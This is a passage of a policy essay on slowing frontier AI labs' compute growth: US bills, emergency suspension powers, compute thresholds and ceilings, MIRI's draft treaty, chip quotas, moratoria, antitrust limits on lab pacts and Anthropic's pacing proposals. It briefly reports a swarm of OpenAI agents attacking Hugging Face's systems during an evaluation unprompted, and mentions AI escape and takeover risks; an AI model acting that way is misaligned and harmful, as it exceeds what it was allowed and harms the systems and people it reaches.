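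The bill's emergency powers are much stronger. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a risk is a present or impending risk that the model would contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident would have to involve help with a weapon, serious crimes committed without human oversight, or escape from human control.

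A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. A company that ignored an order would face a fine of up to $10 million a day, so defying one for 90 days could cost Anthropic $900 million, or 1.3% of its annual revenue. Wilful violations would also be crimes, and executives would probably fear prosecution more than the fines.

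A September draft of the Senate's own bill combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Congress had three serious bills in front of it by 4 December, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

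- The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of this version.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a true licensing law. A developer would need approval before it released an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the company released them or used them internally.

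The SAFE draft also contains the only power in the three bills that, according to Hashim and colleagues, deals directly with the pace of development. A federal AI centre could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or to limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one such input, so the centre could in principle restrict it. Emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law. A lab whose compute grew 2.5-fold a year would have about four times as much by then.

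### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic publicly supported giving governments the power to block AI models in June 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill contained a narrow version of that power.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would allow a model to be suspended only for a foreseeable and imminent risk from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft's harm threshold, as reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), is the same as the FRONTIER Act's: more than 50 people killed or injured, or more than $1 billion of damage. The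 important difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary issue an order, which the developer can then challenge, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court first. Under the draft, no other agency or official could suspend a model.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators, and it would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft didn't tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model.

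The draft would let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected self-certified evaluators to compete by offering labs the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Hashim did think the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its rules on company security and its treatment of AI systems that automate AI research. Anthropic said the part that would override state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

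A good reason to involve a court is that a government that can halt any model could use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over a blacklisting when it published its June proposals. But the FRONTIER Act also guards against abuse: its orders expire, the Secretary must justify them at a hearing, and the developer can appeal to a court. These protections still let the government act before a long case is over.

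Neither bill would let the government block a model because its developer was growing too fast. A lab could multiply its compute tenfold without posing an imminent catastrophic risk as the bills use the term.

### What a licence could refuse

An authority could refuse a training run, a release or a data centre, and each refusal would affect reinvestment differently.

Refusing a release lowers the revenue from each dollar of compute, r in the growth formula. If delays to new models cut that revenue by a fifth in the worked case, and the share left after running costs stays the same, the growth rate falls from 0.45 to 0.31 and compute takes 27 months to double instead of 18. The loss would be smaller if every lab faced the same delay, because customers would have no newer model to switch to. A lab could also keep selling its older models and use the new one in its own research, unless the licence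 covered internal use.

A lab that lost revenue this way would have less money for more chips. But an order against one model would not cancel the lab's minimum payments to suppliers, so the chips it had already ordered would keep arriving.

A lab that is refused permission for a training run would have idle chips only if it had no other use for them. If customers wanted more than the lab could supply, it could use the training chips to serve them and earn more in the short run. Its growth would suffer later, once its models fell behind or it needed fewer chips.

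Refusing permission for a new data centre directly limits the stock of compute and would do the most to slow reinvestment. If the company in the worked case could replace old machines but not add capacity, it would spend $25 billion of its $70 billion surplus on replacements and have $45 billion left to save or pay out.

A licence would also be the hardest limit to design. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute, so a licence that applied only to labs would miss the cloud companies that build for them. If it covered only new data centres, a lab could still expand by outbidding others for space in existing ones. The authority would therefore need to approve how much compute each developer used, whoever owned it. Local officials already issue permits for data centres, but they consider things such as land, water and electricity, and seldom consider which AI company will use the chips.

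### Whether training compute is still a good measure

Thresholds that once applied to a handful of models will soon apply to many. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models were above 10²⁵ FLOP and two were above 10²⁶. By the end of 2028, they expected 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (45 to 148).

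They started from the total compute used for AI, which they assumed would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. They then divided this training compute among large and small models in the same proportions as developers did from 2017 to 2023. Their data leave out many less notable models, which makes the forecast too low, but also include models that might never be sold in Europe or the United States.

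As the count grows, the regulator's staff would have to watch 165 models instead of 30 and could give less attention to the largest. The growth matters little for the leader, which crossed both thresholds long ago.

Caputo sees a deeper problem with laws that count only training compute, because they miss improvements that come from spending more compute on reasoning while a model answers a question. In 2025 several leading labs were reportedly disappointed with their latest pretraining runs, and some researchers thought that developers were running short of good text, but models were improving by reasoning for longer. A smaller model that does this might match a larger one that the law covers, and many more companies could build it.

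This objection can be partly answered. Caputo relied on press reports and acknowledged that experts disagreed about them. California's law and the FRONTIER Act also count compute used to improve a model after pretraining, including through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. But neither counts compute used to answer customers' questions or run most research experiments. Kumar and Manning assumed that 60–70% of AI compute goes to uses other than training released models. A lab could therefore double its total compute without making any single training run larger.

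*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents.

These are the costs of running a model, and they partly reflect cheaper chips, so they don't measure how fast the compute needed for training falls. Even a much slower decline would weaken a fixed threshold. If the training compute needed for a dangerous ability fell threefold a year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, which is well below the American thresholds and barely above the European one. The leading company would still be covered because it would be training far larger models, but the companies behind it might not be.

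### Updating the threshold

Defenders of thresholds reply that regulators can change the number. The European Commission can move its threshold up or down. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require a review at least every two years and let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold but not lower it. Raising it would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but the official could not lower it to cover a dangerous model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year in the compute used for frontier models, so training runs could become 16 to 25 times larger between reviews held two years apart.

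A threshold can also be tied to the largest training run so far, so that it rises automatically as that run is surpassed. Kumar and Manning expect that a law covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run would apply to a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. The regulator would have to know the size of the largest run, which is another reason to require reports.

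The other reply is to regulate companies by their size, which doesn't depend on how they train their models. The three state laws already do this to some extent. The FRONTIER Act's spending test is more useful for finding the leader, because it counts money spent on AI development however the company records it in its accounts or tax filings. Rented chips count as well as purchased ones, and a company can't drop below the test by reporting a loss. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research computing in 2025, which would be enough on its own to meet the $10 billion test. The bill would then require OpenAI to accept continuing audits, but it wouldn't set a ceiling on how much compute the company could buy or rent.

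## Fixed ceilings on computing power

A compute ceiling is an amount of compute that nobody may exceed, whatever they pay or report. People who think only a ceiling would restrain rich companies point out that such a company can easily live with other limits. It can escape a levy on profit by spending the profit on chips, and it can train models of any size once it accepts the duties that come with a compute threshold. It can't pay to exceed a ceiling, as long as someone can count the chips.

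In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues for ceilings on computing power partly because chips are easier to count than almost anything else in AI. Anyone can copy software for almost nothing and send it across a border, but AI hardware is scarce, expensive and very hard to make. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Aguirre concludes that a government could check compliance with the help of a handful of large companies.

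In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) also argue for setting a low limit early, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. If a lab trains a dangerous one, governments will have to control how people use it as well as how labs train its successors. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify such a limit.

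Both proposals aim to prevent superintelligence, so they don't necessarily stop a leader from buying more chips.

### Aguirre's two ceilings

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the campaign group Future of Life Institute, proposes two limits in the chapter *How to not build AGI*. No more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total could go into a model's output, and no AI system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The speed limit is meant for systems that think much faster than people, which could be dangerous even if training them took a modest amount of computation.

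The total includes data preparation and fine-tuning. According to the essay's *Appendixes*, it also includes the training of any other AI model that supplied data. Suppose a lab trains one model with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then uses its output to train a second model with the same amount of compute. The second model counts as 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP and exceeds the limit. Without this rule, a lab could avoid the ceiling by splitting the work between models.

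When Aguirre published the essay in March 2025, no lab had used as much as 10²⁷ FLOP. If the largest runs were just above 10²⁶ FLOP that April and have grown four- to fivefold a year since, they would have reached 10²⁷ between September and December 2026. In that case, the ceiling would probably constrain the leading labs now.

Enforcement would start in the United States, where the government would ask companies to stop any run that might exceed the limit. It could lift the pause if other countries didn't follow. Within about a year, it would require every cluster able to perform 10¹⁸ FLOP per second to get regular permission from a remote "governor", a system that receives usage data and approves further computing. Without that permission, the chips would stop. The United States, China and other chip-making countries would then create an international agency, which would receive the same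 data and could raise or lower the limits. Models above either ceiling would stay illegal until the countries agreed to raise it.

### The speed limit in chips and dollars

Aguirre's limit on computing speed is the same as the threshold at which the revoked US executive order required owners to report their data centres, equivalent to about 100,000 Nvidia H100s. That many chips would cost about $3.1 billion at the price Scher and colleagues give, $500,000 for 16.

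Nvidia's newer B200 makes the ceiling cheaper to reach. Aguirre equates 10¹⁸ FLOP per second with about 100 B200s costing $5 million, so the ceiling would be 10,000 chips, or $500 million. But a B200 reaches that speed only when it uses shorter, less precise numbers. With 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, it performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, which raises the ceiling to about 44,000 chips, or $2.2 billion. Anthropic spends that much on compute in about three weeks. The amount of hardware permitted could vary more than fourfold depending on how the law defines an operation.

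A cluster at the speed limit would need about nine and a half months to perform 10²⁷ FLOP if it ran at 40% of its full speed.

Both ceilings apply to a model or a connected system, and neither limits how much computing power a company may own. A lab with a million B200s could run 22 separate clusters at the speed limit, each serving different customers, and keep reinvesting as long as those customers paid. The 10²⁷ FLOP ceiling would do more to reduce the leader's advantage than to limit reinvestment, because rivals could catch up to it while the leader could go no higher.

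### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues set much lower limits. They measure hardware in H100-equivalents, the computing capacity of one H100.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs advance reporting, approved methods, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
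| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed only in declared and monitored buildings |

Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with an undeclared cluster just under the size limit would struggle to train a banned model. Such a cluster costs $500,000, which Anthropic spends about every seven minutes. Training some existing models, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took more compute than the ceiling allows. DeepSeek-V3 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

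Countries would have 120 days to list their larger clusters and move them into declared buildings. A new technical body would coordinate inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use, and could rerun a sample of the work operators declared. If it couldn't tell what chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient.

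A country that broke the agreement could face closer monitoring, the loss of hardware, and sanctions. As a last resort, other members could sabotage its AI projects or destroy its data centres by military force. A country that left would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

The draft is weakest against the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. They would be the only initial members of its Executive Council, which must agree unanimously before it acts and must approve any surprise inspection. Either country could therefore block a surprise inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. The other could still act alone, but attacking a nuclear power's data centres would risk a far larger war. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the will to sign such an agreement. They also estimate that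 if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

The most important clause for reinvestment would let the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world's factories make each year, allowing for replacements and modest growth. The training ban alone would let companies keep running existing models, so a leader could still earn money from them and buy chips to serve more customers. A limit on chip production would directly restrict the leader's total compute, though its share would still depend on who got the chips.

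### Chip quotas under the AI Diffusion Rule

The United States has come close to limiting hardware by quantity, though only abroad. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before leaving office. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describe it as an attempt to balance controlling advanced technology, promoting American products, and gaining leverage for deals with individual countries.

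The rule divided the world into three groups. Buyers in the United States and 18 close allies had no quota. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could get almost no advanced chips. Every other country had a quota of 790 million units of processing performance for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,824 units each. A country could double its quota by signing a security agreement with Washington, and small orders didn't count towards the quota.

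Large cloud companies from the United States and its allies could apply for approval to build outside the quotas. An approved company had to keep at least 75% of its AI compute in the United States and the allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with a million H100-equivalents could therefore place up to 250,000 outside the allied group, with at most 70,000 in any one country there.

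Because these limits were percentages, a company that doubled its compute at home could also double it abroad. The rule would have affected where a leading American lab got its compute, but not how much it could get. The fixed quotas would have most affected companies in countries such as India and Malaysia, which might otherwise have become competitors or hosts for new data centres.

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and not enforce it. It said the rule would burden companies and damage relations with friendly countries by treating them as second-tier. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* raised a related concern that countries with large AI ambitions, such as Malaysia, India and the United Arab Emirates, might turn to Chinese technology.

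Finding a replacement has proved difficult. The department withdrew another planned rule on 13 March 2026 (Reuters, *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips*, 2026). That rule would have made even close allies invest more in American data centres before they could buy large quantities of chips.

The quotas never took effect, so there is no evidence of how well officials could have enforced them. They do show how vulnerable a ceiling is to a change of government. A leader that expected the next administration to lift a ceiling could keep its sites and suppliers ready.

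### Moratoria on new data centres

A moratorium on data centres limits the buildings that house chips. At the federal level, it is only a proposal. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March 2026 to stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed national safeguards. The Trump administration has instead tried to speed up permits.

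Maine's legislature passed a temporary statewide ban on large new data centres in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Lawmakers in several other states have introduced similar bills.

Local moratoria do have the force of law. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after residents opposed a large project, and other cities and counties have adopted their own. These governments usually want time to write rules on water, electricity, noise and land use. A local moratorium may delay a project, but a leading lab can usually find another site.

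A national moratorium would be much harder to avoid, though owners could still put better chips in existing buildings. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* projected that a future cluster equivalent to 27 million H100s would need 7.4 gigawatts, or about 274 watts per H100-equivalent. An H100 draws up to 700 watts before cooling, so an owner who replaced H100s with chips that efficient could get at least two and a half times as much compute from the same electricity. A moratorium would also make existing sites more valuable, which would help companies that had already reserved them. The leading company's share of total compute might rise even if its own compute grew more slowly.

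### How much compute new ideas need

A fixed ceiling on compute becomes less effective as methods improve, just as a fixed threshold does. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A ceiling therefore limits ability for long only if it also slows the search for better methods.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how much compute developing algorithmic innovations takes. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used to develop two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he added up the compute used for experiments in the paper that introduced it and noted the speed of the hardware. The experiments for the transformer, the design behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight chips.

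He then asked how many of these innovations researchers could have developed under a cap. Limiting their total compute to the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half, as would limiting their hardware to eight H100s. Nine of the 36 needed almost no total compute because they were faster ways to do the same calculation, although some of those needed many chips for testing.

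Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the total compute required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, Barnett expects the median innovation in 2028 to need about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might slow research noticeably. Aguirre's ceiling is a thousand times higher and would not affect most experiments.

Barnett's figures could be wrong in either direction. Published papers leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing on large models, so finding an innovation may take far more compute than he estimated. But researchers under a cap would waste less compute and look for ideas that need less of it. He didn't measure how much each innovation improved the models, so half of the innovations could account for much more or much less than half of the progress. His list also excludes secret methods at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google,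 and everything labs do after pretraining.

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow the search for better methods much. He also co-wrote the MIRI draft, and his conclusion helps explain why the draft restricts research as well as compute.

### How slower compute growth could delay progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reaches a result more favourable to ceilings. It uses a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The measure is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025 this length doubled about every seven months, while the compute used for AI research also grew exponentially.

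In their model, task length Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, A. Labs improve A by running experiments, which use compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. After a while, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Writing g for a growth rate, this gives

g(Y) = γ · [g(C) + (λ/β) · g(E)]

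where γ is the percentage gain in task length from 1% more training compute. If training and experimental compute both grow half as fast, so does task length.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family used similar methods but different amounts of compute. Task length rose with compute roughly as their theory predicts, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They call the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

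They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks with a 50% success rate would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI with an 80% success rate on those tasks would arrive seven years later than the old trend implies. This slowdown reflects forecast spending, not a legal limit, but a law that slowed compute growth equally would have the same effect in the model.

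The paper estimates that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold. If those rates hold, a ceiling that froze training compute but did not restrict experiments would cut the growth rate of task length by about 55%. Task length would then double about every 15 months instead of every seven.

A ceiling on all research compute would have a much larger effect. Algorithms would still improve, but more and more slowly. If β were 1, a value chosen only for illustration, they would become 6 times better in four years instead of 150 times better.

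These results assume that compute is the only limit on research. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates on fixed hardware. If AI can do the work of many more researchers without needing many large experiments, a ceiling would slow progress much less than the paper predicts. Barnett's count gives some reason to expect this, since many useful ideas needed little compute. A ceiling on training would still take away the gains from making models larger.

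### Stockpiling and the later jump

A common objection to a ceiling is that ending it could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Chip makers would keep producing chips and researchers would keep finding better methods while the ceiling was in place, and the leading developer would be ready to use both when it ended. If that developer's hardware grew 2.5-fold a year for three years, it would have nearly 16 times as much. If methods improved threefold a year, each operation would become 27 times as useful. The first model trained after the ceiling could then be equivalent to one trained with more than 400 times as much compute. Society might have adapted more easily to steady progress.

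Supporters can reply that the leader would end up no further ahead than without a ceiling, and that everyone else would have had three more years to prepare. This is a good answer if the ceiling ends by agreement after researchers have made AI safer, but it is less convincing if the ceiling collapses. The larger the unused capacity, the more a company or country could gain by breaking the limit first.

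The objection applies most strongly to ceilings like Aguirre's, which limit models but let companies keep buying chips. A lab could use the chips to serve customers until the ceiling ended, then switch them to training. A limit on chip production, like the one in MIRI's draft, would remove most of the hardware part of the jump. The leader could still save its surplus cash, but it would have to wait for factories to make the chips. MIRI's limits on research are meant to reduce the part of the jump that comes from better methods, but these limits would be much harder to enforce.

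If a country used its existing chips to break out of the agreement, others might have little time to react. Dismantling the chips and chip factories could extend that time to a decade or more, but the world would lose the benefits of existing AI. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips and monitor them, and they accept some risk of a breakout.

A ceiling could instead rise on a schedule. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario presented as a recommendation, has the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan lets AI capabilities rise gradually while the companies share a compute ceiling. If a training ceiling doubled every 18 months while the leader's hardware grew 2.5-fold a year, permitted training would be four times larger after three years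 and the hardware nearly 16 times larger. If the ceiling then ended, the leader could make its training runs only about four times larger, compared with nearly 16 times under a fixed ceiling. The rising ceiling would still limit the leader throughout, but governments would have to let models keep growing.

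## Agreements and laws to slow the leading labs together

Until a government sets a limit, a lab that wants to slow down has to do it alone or persuade its rivals to join in. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training, even alone, if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. The company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026.

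Anthropic reasoned that if a careful lab stops, less careful labs will take the lead and build equally powerful AI with weaker safeguards. A similar argument applies to compute, because rivals would buy any scarce chips that Anthropic gave up.

Roger Dearnaley put rough numbers on this argument in a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). In his example, a lab thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if the lab stays in the race and a 60% chance if it leaves. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely, even though staying carries an alarming 20% chance of disaster. The weakness is that each lab estimates these odds itself. If every lab believes it is the careful one, none will stop, however dangerous the race becomes.

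In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presented evidence that its Claude models were speeding up the company's own research and engineering. Anthropic also suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on the treaties that limited intermediate-range nuclear missiles. It said all the leading labs would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down. It is hard to tell whether he is right, because until a shared slowdown is on offer, a lab can support one without giving anything up.

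### The staff letter and Amodei's three steps

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of the labs signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which the most capable models improve, without stopping development. In a comment that appears in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until someone can turn it off. Another commenter did not know how anyone would measure the speed limit.

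Dario Amodei took up the letter's phrase in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons why he changed his mind about slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

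He proposed three steps:

- Embedded evaluators. Each lab gives outside experts the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
- Democratic coordination. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
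- Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to study today's models. He argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. But he wants to slow the growth of models' capabilities, and a lab could do that while still buying as many chips as it could afford.

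Sam Altman replied two days later that OpenAI did not intend to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the lab led by Demis Hassabis, for several weeks. As reported, Lehane did not mention Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.

### The antitrust obstacle

These statements soon became evidence in court. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, relies on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The plaintiffs don't have to show that any lab has a monopoly. They want an injunction and damages of three times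 their losses.

The plaintiffs argue that the labs' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. In their view, Amodei's essay was the offer and Altman's reply was the acceptance. Amodei had written that the labs would need a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. The plaintiffs treat this as proof that the labs knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. Stan notes that the plaintiffs do not accuse the labs of inventing the safety concerns.

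Good intentions may not be much of a defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding because it thought price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept the argument that competition itself was dangerous, and left that judgement to Congress. An agreement to hold back technology can also break the law even if it doesn't fix prices. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American car makers for agreeing to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled.

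Even so, the plaintiffs must prove that the labs made an agreement that restrained competition, not just that they said publicly that they wanted to slow down and were talking. The plaintiffs must also show that the agreement harmed them, which may be hard because Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR, which tests AI models, estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The plaintiffs could answer that progress would have been even faster without the agreement, but that is difficult to measure.

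As of early December 2026, the court doesn't appear to have ruled in the case, and neither Congress nor the administration appears to have granted the labs an antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act may already offer a route. It lets the government approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust suits. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It is unclear whether an agreement to slow AI progress would qualify.

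Antitrust risk gives the labs a strong reason to prefer legislation to a private pact. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even when the companies stand to gain from the result. If a law then set the pace, each lab could obey it without making any agreement with its rivals.

### What the White House accord covers

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Musk, Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed for the companies, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They committed themselves to four layers of control:

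- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

None of these layers limits compute, the size of a training run or the speed at which models may improve. The signatories also implicitly rejected a shared limit when they wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

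The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding, and the signatories left open whether a later law should include the same measures. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks described it as the companies "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump used the same occasion to repeat his support for building data centres quickly. A Reuters/Ipsos poll earlier that month had found that 55% of Americans thought it would be good to slow AI development. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but named no members.

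The accord may still help a later limit work. An outside auditor who already knows a lab's systems could also check how the lab uses its chips. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which gives them a reason to talk. But a president's signature doesn't exempt the companies from the Sherman Act, and if they moved from discussing testing methods to discussing release dates, they would face the same legal risk as before.

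### A wait before new models build the next ones

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Under the last, the government would block the training or release of models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Amodei would also let states pass stronger laws in most areas.

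The speed limit would require a lab to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic is starting with 14 days (Parekh, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, 2026). It calls the wait experimental and applies it to each model that "advances the frontier" (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). Amodei said the wait could lengthen over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

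The effect depends on how often a lab finishes a new model, which the table assumes is every 90 days. The last row shows a longer wait that the AI Futures Project has proposed.

| Wait | What the lab's researchers can use |
|---|---|
| 14 days | The newest model for 84% of the time |
| 60 days | The newest model for 33% of the time |
| 90 days | Always at least one model behind |
| 9 months | Always at least three models behind |

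Anthropic's 14 days would therefore make little difference to its research, while the legal wait that Amodei proposes could keep the newest model out of the research process for most or all of the time that it is the lab's best model. The wait would slow progress little if each model is only slightly better than the last at AI research. If the gains are large, it would slow a lab most when self-improvement is fastest, which is what Amodei wants.

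The wait doesn't restrict sales, so a lab could sell a new model from the first day and use the revenue to order more chips while its own researchers were still using the old one.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

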